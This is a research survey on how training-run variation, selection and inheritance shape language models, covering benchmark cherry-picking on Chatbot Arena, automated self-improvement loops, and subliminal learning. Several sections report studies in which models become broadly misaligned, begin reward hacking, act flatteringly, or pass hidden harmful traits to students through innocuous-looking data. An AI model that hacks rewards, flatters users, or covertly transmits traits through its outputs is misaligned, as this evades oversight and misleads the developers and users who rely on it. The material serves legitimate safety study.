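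Loss still predicts much of a model's performance. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of several sizes trained with different strategies for stretching limited data, and found that their average benchmark results fell on a single curve when plotted against loss on held-out text. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a weaker link after fine-tuning. Runs with lower loss generally produced better answers, with rank correlations between 0.38 and 0.88 in absolute value, where 1 would mean that loss ranked the runs perfectly.

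*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) most directly challenges the idea that models with equal loss can behave differently. The researchers fine-tuned models on bad advice in narrow areas such as finance, which tends to make models harmful on unrelated questions too. In most cases, the lower the loss on the bad advice, the worse the general behavior. They then retrained one model under various learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that had learned the advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no meaningful exception. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that this kind of general misbehavior was highly sensitive to seemingly minor features of the training data.

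Zhang's search covered one model, one dataset and one kind of change, and every run learned from the same harmful answers. It shows that runs with equal loss do not always differ in behavior. Training did let some traits vary, such as the shortcut in BERT and the durability of refusals in Lu's branches. The outer loop can select on such a trait, but only if the difference shows up in a test, in use or in a later stage of training.

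### Blind and directed variation

A new seed, like a mutation, produces *blind* variation, since nobody picks it for its effect on the model. *Directed* variation comes from informed changes, such as when an engineer adds safety text to make a model refuse more reliably, or an AI agent edits the recipe after studying test results. A sweep over learning rates is partly both, since engineers choose the range from experience but don't know which value in it will work best.

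When someone aims at a trait and knows how to move it, deliberate changes to training produce most of the difference between runs. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to small runs and used it to choose four new orders for the training problems. Compared with four ordinary orders, the chosen ones delayed the onset of hacking by 97 percent on average, far more than the 24 percent error between groups of runs under one recipe. *DACE* (2026) compared two methods of safety training on a 7-billion-parameter model, with three seeds for each. The main differences in safety between the methods were ten to a hundred times the spread between seeds, but the differences in following instructions and in answering harmless requests were no larger than that spread.

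These comparisons probably overstate the effect of directed change, because researchers tend to publish methods that worked. Kirouane and Petrocheilos built five more collections of Greek text to try to raise accuracy, and none had an effect they could distinguish from that of changing the seed. Sometimes the data determines the direction of a change and the seed affects its size. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five runs for each combination of model and dataset all produced more harmful answers than the original model, but the increase varied from run to run.

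*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 150 small models failed to refuse harmful requests. It attributed 49 percent of the variance to the pretraining data, 32 percent to the pretraining run and 19 percent to the post-training seed, all with wide margins of error. No such split holds in general. Trying radically different data will raise the share due to the developer's choices, while the seed may matter more when a developer makes small adjustments to a mature recipe.

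A deliberate change to the training recipe can also affect traits the developer did not have in mind. A developer who ended pretraining on web text to improve general knowledge would also have made the model's refusals less durable, without intending to or seeing any sign of it in the usual tests. For such traits, the change is another source of unplanned variation, and it can have a larger effect than a new seed.

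### How many full-scale alternatives a developer has

Most of this evidence comes from small models or short runs, because repeating a large pretraining run costs too much. *DataDecide* (2025), a suite built to test how well small trials predict the best data for larger models, covers 25 data collections, but its largest models have one billion parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten pretraining runs at 7 billion parameters, each on 210 billion tokens. The main run behind the larger Olmo 3 model took about 120 times as much computation as one of those ten, if computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. Heineman and colleagues consider training several large models for comparison too expensive in most development work. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which found that the seed could change whether a maze-solving program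 pursued a color or a shape, describes repeating such experiments on the most advanced models as infeasible.

In pretraining, most of the variety is among small trial runs. Developers usually keep only the recipe from these trials, so a trait that came from a lucky random seed is lost when its model is discarded. The variation that reaches the full-size run is mostly directed.

Post-training takes little enough compute to repeat at full size, and the developer keeps the chosen run's weights, including any effects of its random seed. But the full-size candidates for Olmo 3, two in midtraining and four in the first stage of post-training, all came from the same pretraining run, so they shared whatever that run had already fixed.

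Commercial developers rarely publish how many full-size candidates they train at each stage, how many checkpoints they test, or how differently the candidates behave. It is also unknown how much two of the largest models would differ if a developer pretrained them from different random seeds. Zhao's results suggest that larger models agree more on any particular skill. O'Brien's 120-billion-parameter runs all started from the same pretrained model, but their harmful behavior still varied widely.

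## How developers choose among runs, and how strong the choice is

Developers choose among candidates before, during and after a full-size run. How much a choice improves the result depends on the number of candidates, how much they differ and how accurately the tests measure their differences.

### Forms of choice

Early in a project, developers usually run hyperparameter sweeps on small models and keep only the winning setting. After a post-training sweep, they keep the winning weights too.

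A developer can stop a run early, usually because the score on held-out data has leveled off or begun to fall. After the run, the developer can compare saved checkpoints in a similar way and go back to one from before reward hacking began. Checkpoints from late in pretraining differ little in score. The best of the 30 late checkpoints that Heineman and colleagues compared was probably less than a percentage point above the average.

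If a run goes wrong, the developer can repeat it with a new seed. This removes failures but does little to sort the runs that succeed. If the quality of runs follows a bell curve and the developer repeats only the worst 4 percent, the average rises by just 0.09 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is a measure of spread, and about two thirds of a bell curve lies within one of the average.)

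Near the end of development, developers often have to choose which of several finished candidates to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as very common. The candidates differ in their post-training or hyperparameters, and each is better at some tasks, though their overall performance is similar. The developer has to compromise across many tests, and a clear lead on a public leaderboard can decide the choice.

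A developer can also decline to release any of the new models and keep the current one in service. Suppose new models are as likely to be worse than the current one as better, with a standard deviation of 1. A developer who releases every new model gains nothing on average, while one who could perfectly identify and reject the worse ones would gain an average of 0.40. Developers can reverse a release too, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an overly flattering update to GPT-4o. Neither decision necessarily ends the model's lineage, because the developer can still use the model to write training data or grade answers.

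### The best of n candidates

Suppose a developer trains n models whose quality follows a bell curve, and a perfect test identifies the best. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives a formula for the expected value of any rank in such a group. For the top rank, measured in standard deviations above the average, it becomes

expected best = n × ∫ x × Φ(x)^(n−1) × φ(x) dx

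Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x. For the best candidate to have quality x, one candidate must have quality x and the other n − 1 must have lower quality. Any of the n candidates could be the best, which is why the formula includes the factor n.

| Candidates | Expected best, in standard deviations above average | Most information the choice can carry, in bits |
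|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.0 |

The first few candidates bring most of the gain. Going from one candidate to ten adds 1.54 standard deviations, and the next 90 add only 0.97. A developer who can afford four full-size post-training runs gets two thirds of the benefit of ten.

These figures hold only if the candidates are independent. If all ten come from one pretraining run, and pretraining accounts for three quarters of the variance in quality, the expected gain from choosing among them falls by half, to 0.77 standard deviations. The developer would have to pretrain again to improve on what the candidates share.

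### The bit limit

The last column of the table gives the maximum information, in bits, that each choice could carry. A choice among n candidates carries log2(n) bits if each was equally likely to win, and fewer if the developer already had a favorite. Picking one of four checkpoints therefore carries at most two bits. The Olmo team chose five mathematics sources out of 25, which can be done in 53,130 ways, so that choice carries at most 15.7 bits.

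Only part of this information concerns the winner. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) analyzes a related procedure, in which a model writes n answers to a prompt and a scorer keeps the best. It proves that this shifts the distribution of answers by at most log(n) − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. The same calculation applies to independent training runs. For ten runs it gives 1.40, which is 2.0 of the 3.3 bits. The other 1.3 bits describe the losing runs, which must all score lower than the winner.

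For comparison, a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.25 carries two bits of information that the model lacked, as much as a choice among four checkpoints. A large pretraining run processes trillions of tokens. Gradient descent doesn't store all of that information in the weights, but training still adds far more than selection does. Choosing one of 100 candidates in each of ten successive generations would add at most 66 bits, about enough to encode eight characters of text.

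Choosing among n independent runs can make a trait at most n times as likely to appear in the chosen run, because at least one of the n must have developed it. If one run in a million develops a complex trait by chance, the run chosen from 100 has at most a one in 10,000 chance of having it. A single round of selection is therefore a poor way to obtain a complex trait that training doesn't already tend to produce. It works much better for a trait that is already common among the candidates. For example, one bit of selection was enough to choose between a BERT that used grammar and one that used the word-overlap shortcut.

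The limit also applies only to the choice among runs. An engineer who reads a model's failed answers and rewrites the training data may put far more information into the next run than any ranking of runs could.

### The winner's curse

Real tests are noisy, so the candidate with the best score is partly the best and partly the luckiest. Suppose ten runs differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 1, and the test adds random error with the same standard deviation. Independent variances (the squares of standard deviations) add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The top score is then 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18 points above average, on average. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each accounts for half of the lead. The winner looks 2.18 points better than a typical run and is really 1.09 points better. In general,

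real lead = apparent lead × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

A perfect test would have picked a run 1.54 points better than average, so the noise makes the chosen run 0.45 points worse, as well as making its score misleading. With only two runs, the one that scores higher would be the better one three times in four.

The two sizes of BERT in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* show that picking the run with the best score can yield a real improvement or almost none. Suppose a developer picked the best of ten runs at each size, and the error rates followed a bell curve. For the smaller model, the chosen run would look 1.2 percentage points better than average but really be less than 0.1 points better. For the larger model, it would look 3.4 points better and really be 3.0 points better.

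Adding test questions can help as much as adding runs. In the example of ten runs, quadrupling the questions would halve the error and raise the winner's real lead from 1.09 to 1.38. Doubling the runs would raise it only to 1.32, and a training run usually costs far more than a test.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, connect the winner's curse to the bit limit. They prove that the expected exaggeration in a chosen result is at most

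σ × √(2 × I)

where σ measures the size of the random error and I is the amount of information about that error that influenced the choice, in natural-logarithm units. If the candidates are all equally good, so that only luck separates them, picking the best of m uses log(m) of such information. For ten candidates and an error of 1, the bound is 2.15, and the true exaggeration is 1.54. If one candidate is far better than the rest, luck has little influence on which one wins, and the exaggeration shrinks.

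The bound also covers a looser style of work that is common in AI development. Russo and Zou imagine an analyst who looks over some data, drops the unpromising parts and reports the strongest pattern in what remains. Counting only the patterns in the final comparison would understate the opportunities for a lucky result, because the analyst could have ended up reporting others. Similarly, when developers consult a benchmark while deciding what to try next, its noise can influence the result before they compare finalists. If they evaluate the finalist on data that played no part in the choice, both I and the bias are zero.

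### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A dispute over the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, centered on how large the winner's curse is in practice. Users see two answers from unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores, adjusting for the strength of each opponent. On the usual scale, a 17-point lead means winning about 52 percent of comparisons.

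Singh and colleagues audited data on two million comparisons and found that some companies privately tested many unreleased variants and published a score only for the one they preferred. The team identified the variants by asking each anonymous model who had trained it. It counted 27 from Meta in the month before Llama 4's release, or 43 including those on the leaderboard for image tasks. It found ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Some members of the team work at Cohere, which develops models that compete on the leaderboard.

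They also tried the tactic themselves. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two finalists for another Cohere release scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The team's simulation estimates are less useful because they conflict. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another.

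The leaderboard's operators disputed much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* maintains that every developer may test several variants, and that the two scores for the identical model have overlapping margins of error. It attributes the simulated gains to an arbitrarily chosen spread. The operators' own simulation found a gain of about 11 points from testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the original simulation conflates luck with real differences in quality, which variants with different training may have. The note argues that helping a developer find the best variant is part of a benchmark's purpose, so only the gain due to luck is a bias, and that this bias shrinks as votes accumulate.

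The arithmetic supports the operators' view of how large the bias is. The best of 50 identical models should score, on average, 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 11 points implies random error with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The identical Cohere entries had margins of roughly 20 points either way. If these are the usual 95 percent margins, the standard deviation was about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical entries would score about 22 points too high. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require a standard deviation of 27 points, which is hard to explain unless the variants really differed.

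That does not answer the complaint about hidden results. In their first reply, the operators stressed that they publish a score only for the model a company releases, and the programmer Simon Willison objected that this does not address the cherry-picking. A company that tests 27 variants and publishes one score hides how many it tested, which readers need to know to judge how much of the score is luck. Even a lead that isn't due to luck shows only that Arena's voters liked the model's answers. In April 2025 the operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 entry was customized to please human judges (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

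The leaderboard has since partly remedied this. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, companies may still test several variants and receive the results privately. If a company then releases one of them, Arena marks that variant's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. These new votes are free of the winner's curse because they played no part in the company's choice. Arena still does not publish the unsuccessful variants' scores.

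### Loops run by AI agents

Software can now run the whole cycle of proposing, training and choosing. In a *self-evolving* system, one model writes practice problems, another trains on them, and the updated models start the next round. *Selection Is Not Learning* (Yang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) examines three such systems: R-Zero, Agent0 and Skill Self-Play. All three choose problems that look learnable, for example because the model solves them only some of the time. They then keep every resulting update, whether or not it helped.

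Whether a problem looked learnable was a poor predictor of whether training on it would improve answers to other questions. The team examined 96 updates in Skill Self-Play on problems whose answers it had verified, and 60 of them did not make correct answers to other questions more probable. The choice of problems also suffered from the winner's curse. Agent0 and R-Zero use the model's most frequent answer as the target. When the team sampled fresh responses, support for the chosen target fell by 8.6 percentage points in Agent0 and 4.1 in R-Zero. The change was close to zero for targets chosen independently of the responses used to score them. About half of the problems selected in Agent0, and 42 percent of those in R-Zero, no longer looked learnable on the fresh responses.

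The researchers' remedy, HeirCommit, evaluates the updated model itself. It freezes the new model, compares it with the current one on questions not used in training or earlier selection, and keeps the new model only if it scores higher. The researchers tested this on 64 updates from each system and used a different set of questions to determine which updates were actually harmful.

| System | Harmful share if every update is kept | Updates HeirCommit kept | Harmful share of those kept | Useful updates retained |
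|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill Self-Play | 58% | 25 of 64 | 16% | 78% |
| R-Zero | 77% | 15 of 64 | 13% | 87% |
| Agent0 | 47% | 33 of 64 | 15% | 82% |

Keeping fewer updates does not by itself explain this improvement, because keeping the same number at random would have left the harmful share unchanged. The counts are small, however, and R-Zero's 13 percent is two harmful updates out of 15. HeirCommit also rejected some useful updates because it relied on a short, noisy test.

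Yang and colleagues also prove why the questions have to be fresh. Take an update that is no better than the current model, and suppose the developer will accept it only if it scores more than β higher on m questions. The chance that it passes by luck is at most

e^(−m × β² ÷ (2 × σ²))

where σ measures the random error on a single question. If the developer trains K branches and uses the same test both to find the best and to decide whether to accept it, each of the K has its own opportunity to be lucky. The bound on the chance of a false success is then K times as large. If the developer uses the first test only to nominate a candidate and then gives that one candidate a new test, K drops out, however many branches came before.

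For example, with 1,000 right-or-wrong questions, a required lead of 10 percentage points and σ equal to 1, the bound for one useless update is 0.7 percent. For ten branches judged on the same test it is 7 percent, and for 100 it is 67 percent. The developer could bring the bound for 100 branches back to 0.7 percent with a single test of about 1,920 questions. The number of questions needed rises only with the logarithm of the number of branches, but an automated loop may try a great many branches. HeirCommit's reported results don't have this guarantee because the team accepted any positive lead, which sets β to zero and the bound to 100 percent.

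HeirCommit is the last step of a larger system, EvoHeir. In each round, EvoHeir trains two branches from the current model and uses 16 questions to choose among the branches and the current model. It then gives the chosen model extra training. The model learns from correct solutions to problems it failed, which were found by other branches or in earlier rounds. The training is also meant to preserve what the model already does on problems it solved. HeirCommit then compares the newly trained model with the current model on 32 fresh questions.

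The team ran ten rounds on four starting models. Averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, the score of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters rose from 25.8 to 31.8 percent with EvoHeir and to 30.0 percent with Agent0, the next-best method. Removing EvoHeir's final confirmation lowered its score to 29.8 percent, a larger drop than removing any other component caused, and roughly doubled the variation between seeds. By the team's accounting, EvoHeir's extra steps use about 24 percent more resources than a basic loop. When the team cut the total budget by a fifth, EvoHeir ranked last of the four methods compared because too little was left for ordinary training.

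Its confirmation test will also count a mistake as correct if the current model makes it consistently, because the answer key comes from that model. A question qualifies only if at least 70 percent of the model's usable answers to it agree.

A model that EvoHeir rejects can still help later models through the solutions it wrote. In an experiment with ten source models that were weaker than the current one, solutions from eight of them improved the model that learned from them.

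Developers compared new models with old ones before language-model agents existed. Yang and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, also had an acceptance test for new versions, and that its successor, AlphaZero, did not.

*When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes CoEvo-RSI, a system in which an AI agent makes more of the decisions. It is designed to improve a language model together with its harness, which is the prompts, tools and control software through which the model acts. The agent studies where the current pair fails, searches an archive of earlier versions and writes several new harnesses. For each harness, it picks an old checkpoint or merges several, choosing how much weight to give each. The system then trains the most promising model on its own successful attempts. The agent decides what to build and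 test, but a fixed evaluator scores the results.

This agent can read records of what went wrong, so it uses much more information than a choice among finished candidates would. However, the system uses one validation set to diagnose failures, to choose among the new pairs and to decide whether a new pair should replace the current one. Under the analysis by Yang and colleagues, this is the harmful kind of reuse, and the validation score is likely to overstate the winner's performance more as the agent tries more variants. Su and colleagues require a new pair to beat the current one by a set margin, which partly protects against lucky wins. The archive also keeps unsuccessful versions, so a checkpoint that loses in one round can become a parent in a later one.

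## What one model passes on to the next

Selecting among training runs changes later models only if they inherit traits from the models selected. The biologist Lamarck thought that parents pass on traits they acquire during life, such as the giraffe's stretched neck. Darwinian theory later incorporated a genetics in which genes shape the body but the body does not rewrite the genes, so a blacksmith's children do not inherit his strong arms. Every change that gradient descent makes to a model's weights is an acquired trait in this sense, and whether it reaches the next model depends on how developers build that model.

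### Five channels

| Channel | What passes | How faithfully | Traits acquired in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | Every learned number | Exactly, until further training changes them | All pass on |
| Imitated outputs | Sampled answers, or the probabilities behind them | In part, and mainly on prompts like those used | Often pass on, usually weakened |
| Synthetic or filtered data | Text the model wrote, or other people's text it selected | Depends on its share of the data | Some pass on |
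| Public text | Whatever people posted of the model's writing | Poorly, mixed with everyone else's | Faint traces, unplanned |
| Recipe | Code, settings, data sources, rewards | Exactly as a document, but each run develops differently | None, unless developers write them in |

Copying a model's weights passes on the traits it acquired in training, even ones nobody has noticed, so this inheritance is almost purely Lamarckian. Lu's six branches, for example, behaved alike after fine-tuning but still carried hidden effects of their last stretch of pretraining.

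Imitation passes on less, and how much depends on what the student is trained on. Sampled answers give it one token at each position, while the teacher's probabilities cover every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. When the student generates the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for it, as with Solar Open 2, the method is called *on-policy distillation*.

A model can also shape its successor by selecting text that it did not write. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tests a method of this kind, due to Aden-Ali and colleagues, on a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. The selecting model scores each pair by how much an instruction s, which describes some trait, strengthens its preference for the better answer:

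w = [log p(better | prompt, s) − log p(worse | prompt, s)] − [log p(better | prompt) − log p(worse | prompt)]

Suppose the selecting model gives the better answer twice the probability of the worse one, and eight times the probability when it has the instruction. The pair's score, w, is then log 8 − log 2, or about 1.39. The researchers kept a subset of high-scoring pairs and trained five models on it, four of them unrelated to the selecting model. This strengthened the trait more than training on a random subset did. A model that only screens or grades data, as Gemma 3 and Qwen3 did for Olmo 3, could therefore pass some of its own tendencies to the model trained on that data.

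A model's public text acts like synthetic data for later models, even though nobody produced it for training. Its effect is usually small because other text dilutes it. Suppose a model names the owl as its favorite animal 60 percent of the time, everyone else does so 12 percent of the time, and the model wrote 1 percent of the relevant text. A successor that matches the mixture will name the owl about 12.5 percent of the time. The effect can be larger if the text shows where it came from, because the successor can then learn to behave like the earlier model in similar contexts.

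Of the things one model passes on to the next, the training recipe is the most like genes. The Olmo team trained many small trial models, kept the best proportions of training data, and discarded the models along with everything they had learned. But engineers also read a model's failed answers and change the recipe in response. The next model then inherits a correction for a trait the earlier model acquired, which fits neither Lamarck's theory nor genetics.

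### Subliminal learning

A model that imitates another can pick up traits that the training text does not appear to contain. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with lists of numbers, and *Nature* published a version of the work in April 2026.

The researchers created a "teacher" by giving a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation, saying that it loved owls. They asked the teacher to continue lists such as "285, 574, 384", filtered out every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format, and drew 10,000 of the remaining answers. They then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the original model without the owl prompt, on those answers and asked it about its favorite animal in many different wordings. The two controls were the original model and a student fine-tuned on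 numbers from a teacher with no favorite animal.

Student models named their teacher model's favorite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for students of a neutral teacher, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026).

The team then used a teacher that had become broadly harmful because it was trained on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the student's training data, but the student still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. One answer, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, became the headline of a news report by Hughes. In a more realistic version, the harmful teacher wrote step-by-step solutions to math problems, and the team kept only those that were correct and looked harmless. The student again became misaligned, while students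 of harmless teachers did not.

Leaks in the filter are an unlikely explanation. Language models could not reliably find the hidden traits in the data when asked to, and neither could the researchers who read many examples. In their replication, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from a neutral teacher's. It scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.50.

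Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why meaningless data can carry a trait. Take the simplest case, with one output and squared error. Teacher and student start from the same weights, and a little training on the trait moves the teacher's weights by t. The student then learns to match the teacher's output on some unrelated input. If j lists the slope of that output for each weight, the teacher's output has shifted by about j · t, meaning each slope times the matching movement, added up. Gradient descent moves the student's weights by rate × (j · t) × j. Its progress in the teacher's direction is therefore

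(student's movement) · t = rate × (j · t)²

A square is never negative, so the student moves toward the teacher or makes no progress, whatever the input.

In a model with two weights, suppose the trait moved the teacher's weights by (0.3, −0.1) and the unrelated input has slopes (1, 2). The teacher's output rises by 0.1. At a rate of 0.5, the student moves by (0.05, 0.10), and its progress is 0.015 − 0.010 = 0.005. A student with different starting weights has different slopes. With slopes of (−1, 2) and the same gap in outputs, it would move by (−0.05, 0.10), and its progress would be −0.015 − 0.010 = −0.025, away from the teacher.

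The theorem covers one very small step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tests many steps in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, and attributes the transfer to the two directions staying aligned throughout training. Cloud and colleagues had used a similar network to show that a student could learn to recognize digits without seeing a handwritten digit or any of the teacher's outputs for the ten digit classes.

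### Transfer between different models

The theorem suggests that transfer should fail when teacher and student start from different weights, and at first it seemed to fail. Training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano passed traits to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. According to the 2025 summary, the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model. The abstract of the *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, widens this condition to "same (or behaviourally matched)" base models.

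Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since shown in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that shared starting weights make transfer much stronger but are not necessary. They used Pythia, a family of small research models, and varied one feature of the pretraining at a time. They retrained two models after finding that some models released as having different starting weights actually had the same ones. They measured each student's probability of naming the teacher's animal and compared it with the highest probability among the control students.

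| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo (different architectures) | 14% | 2.5 points |

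Even the weaker rows are well beyond chance. For Pythia models that differed in both respects, the number of students above every control was more than eight times the number that chance would exceed only 5 percent of the time. Most of those students gained little, though one gained 61 points. The strongest transfers between Pythia models often came after training so long that it weakened the student's general command of language, so they may overstate what happens in practice.

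The team also identified some of what carried the signal. They counted how often the biased teacher's answers began with each number, then built lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists produced 40 to 92 percent of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent in four OLMo models. Shuffling the numbers across answers had nearly eliminated the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, so how the signal is encoded seems to differ from model to model.

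A model's ability to teach a preference to another model turned out to be separate from its ability to learn one. The smallest Pythia model in the on-policy experiments passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters but picked up little from any of them. Early in pretraining, checkpoints could transmit a preference before they could acquire one.

Transfer also depends on how the student is trained. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additions. Their *rank* limits how complex they can be. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA is not required. Nief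 and colleagues' other main finding, that the learned trait mostly disappears without the system prompt used in training, has held up better. A Qwen student that had learned to favor wolves said it favored them in 50 percent of answers with that prompt and 13 percent without it, compared with 9 percent for the original model.

Transfer also depends on the trait. In the replication by van der Weijden and colleagues, a Qwen student whose teacher loved Trump answered "Donald Trump" about 78 percent of the time, against 0.06 percent for the control. Students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. The Ministral model showed almost no effect for any trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes an explanation based on steering vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that make the model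 show a trait when added during use. Preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no direction that worked this way, and they did not transfer. Tang and colleagues saw the same correlation between steering and transfer, but it disappeared once they controlled for the strength of the teacher's preference.

A student model inherits more from its teacher than the single trait being measured. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher's trait also strengthens related traits in the student. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a student trained on numbers as the text encoder for an image generator, and the generator drew the teacher's preferred animal more often. They also identified the hidden trait of nearly every student from its weights alone.

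Developers rarely train on number lists, so experiments with ordinary text are better evidence about real lineages. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teachers paraphrased neutral text, and two of five animal preferences passed strongly to the students. Tang and Yen's *Imprinting* (2026) comes closest to commercial practice. They trained two copies of Qwen3-32B on 22 scenarios in which reaching a goal would risk harm to people, one to accept the harm and the other to avoid it. Both copies then answered science and mathematics questions, and the researchers kept only the questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly. They trained students on these answers, using three other base models, including an older and smaller Qwen, and tested how often each student avoided harm in new scenarios.

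| | From the harm-accepting teacher | From the harm-avoiding teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teachers themselves | 24.9% | 56.3% | 31.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B students | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B students | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 points |

The gap between the students was at least three quarters as large as the gap between their teachers, although the students had different starting weights and were trained on no text about safety. Much of the signal was in the roughly 2 percent of tokens where the other teacher would have written a different word. Excluding those tokens from training cut the gap to 19.6 points for Qwen and 9.5 for Granite, while excluding the same number of random tokens did not narrow it appreciably. The difference remained when another model rewrote the answers, and the rewriting sometimes added that model's own tendencies. The effect was weaker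 with teachers built from a Mistral model, and almost absent in one of those pairings.

This does not contradict *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), which found much weaker transfer between models than within one. Full answers in ordinary language carry far more meaning that is common to different model families than number lists do, and they give the student much more to learn from.

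### Ten generations

A trait that fades by half at every step is gone in a few generations, so how fast it fades matters more than whether it passes on once. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured this rate. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, and each copy then generated 30,000 lists of numbers. A filter removed any list containing words. A fresh copy of the original model was trained on the remaining lists, then generated lists for the next copy, and so on for ten generations. Only the first model in each chain was trained on text about owls.

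All of the first models' test answers mentioned owls, while the original model never mentioned them. The rate fell to 55.6 percent in the next generation and 21.1 percent in the tenth. After the first drop, each generation kept on average about 90 percent of its predecessor's rate. The loss also slowed, but ten generations are too few to tell whether the trait would eventually disappear.

These three chains were not typical, because the team picked two of them for having first models that produced many usable lists. Among eight first models that differed only in their seeds and all mentioned owls every time, the share of lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 percent. In a fourth chain, the trait died out because the first model kept answering in words and almost nothing passed. A lineage can therefore end at its first step for a reason that testing the teacher's preferences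 would not reveal.

Traits could also persist without appearing in a model's answers. When the team removed Qwen's default system prompt, which had been present during training, none of the 180 answers from the tenth generation mentioned an owl. But the models' internal activity still differed from the original's in the same direction as their teachers'. The team averaged this difference for each tenth-generation model and added it to the original's activity. The original then named owls in 19 percent of its answers, even without the system prompt. This is similar to carrying a recessive gene, though nobody has tested whether a model that shows no sign of a trait in any setting can pass it on.

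In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran chains in which the training text openly displayed the trait. The trait mostly decayed or held steady in these chains too. The main exception was a model trained repeatedly, without a restart, to prefer its own outputs.

### What imitation loses

Imitation loses some traits entirely, because a student cannot copy behavior that the teacher shows only on prompts absent from the student's training. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores only what the student writes, so the student mostly becomes more like the teacher in things it already tends to do (*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, 2026). Tang and Yen's students took on their teachers' attitude to harm in business decisions, but the students' willingness to comply with openly harmful requests followed no consistent pattern.

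Over many generations, imitation can also lose variety. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this in *Nature* as *model collapse*: when each model trains on text from the one before, the range of outputs degrades. A simple calculation shows part of the reason. Let D be the chance that two texts drawn at random are of different kinds. Suppose each generation sees n texts from its predecessor and reproduces their proportions exactly. Rare kinds sometimes miss the sample, and on average

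new D = old D × (1 − 1/n)

With 100 texts per generation, 37 percent of the variety remains after 100 generations. Population geneticists use the same formula for genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants in a small population. Real models also make errors when learning the proportions, which can speed up the decline.

The forecast changes if developers keep their old data. Suppose they start with n texts by people and add n new ones from the latest model each time, always training on the whole pile. The k-th addition then multiplies D by only

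1 − 1/(n × (k + 1)²)

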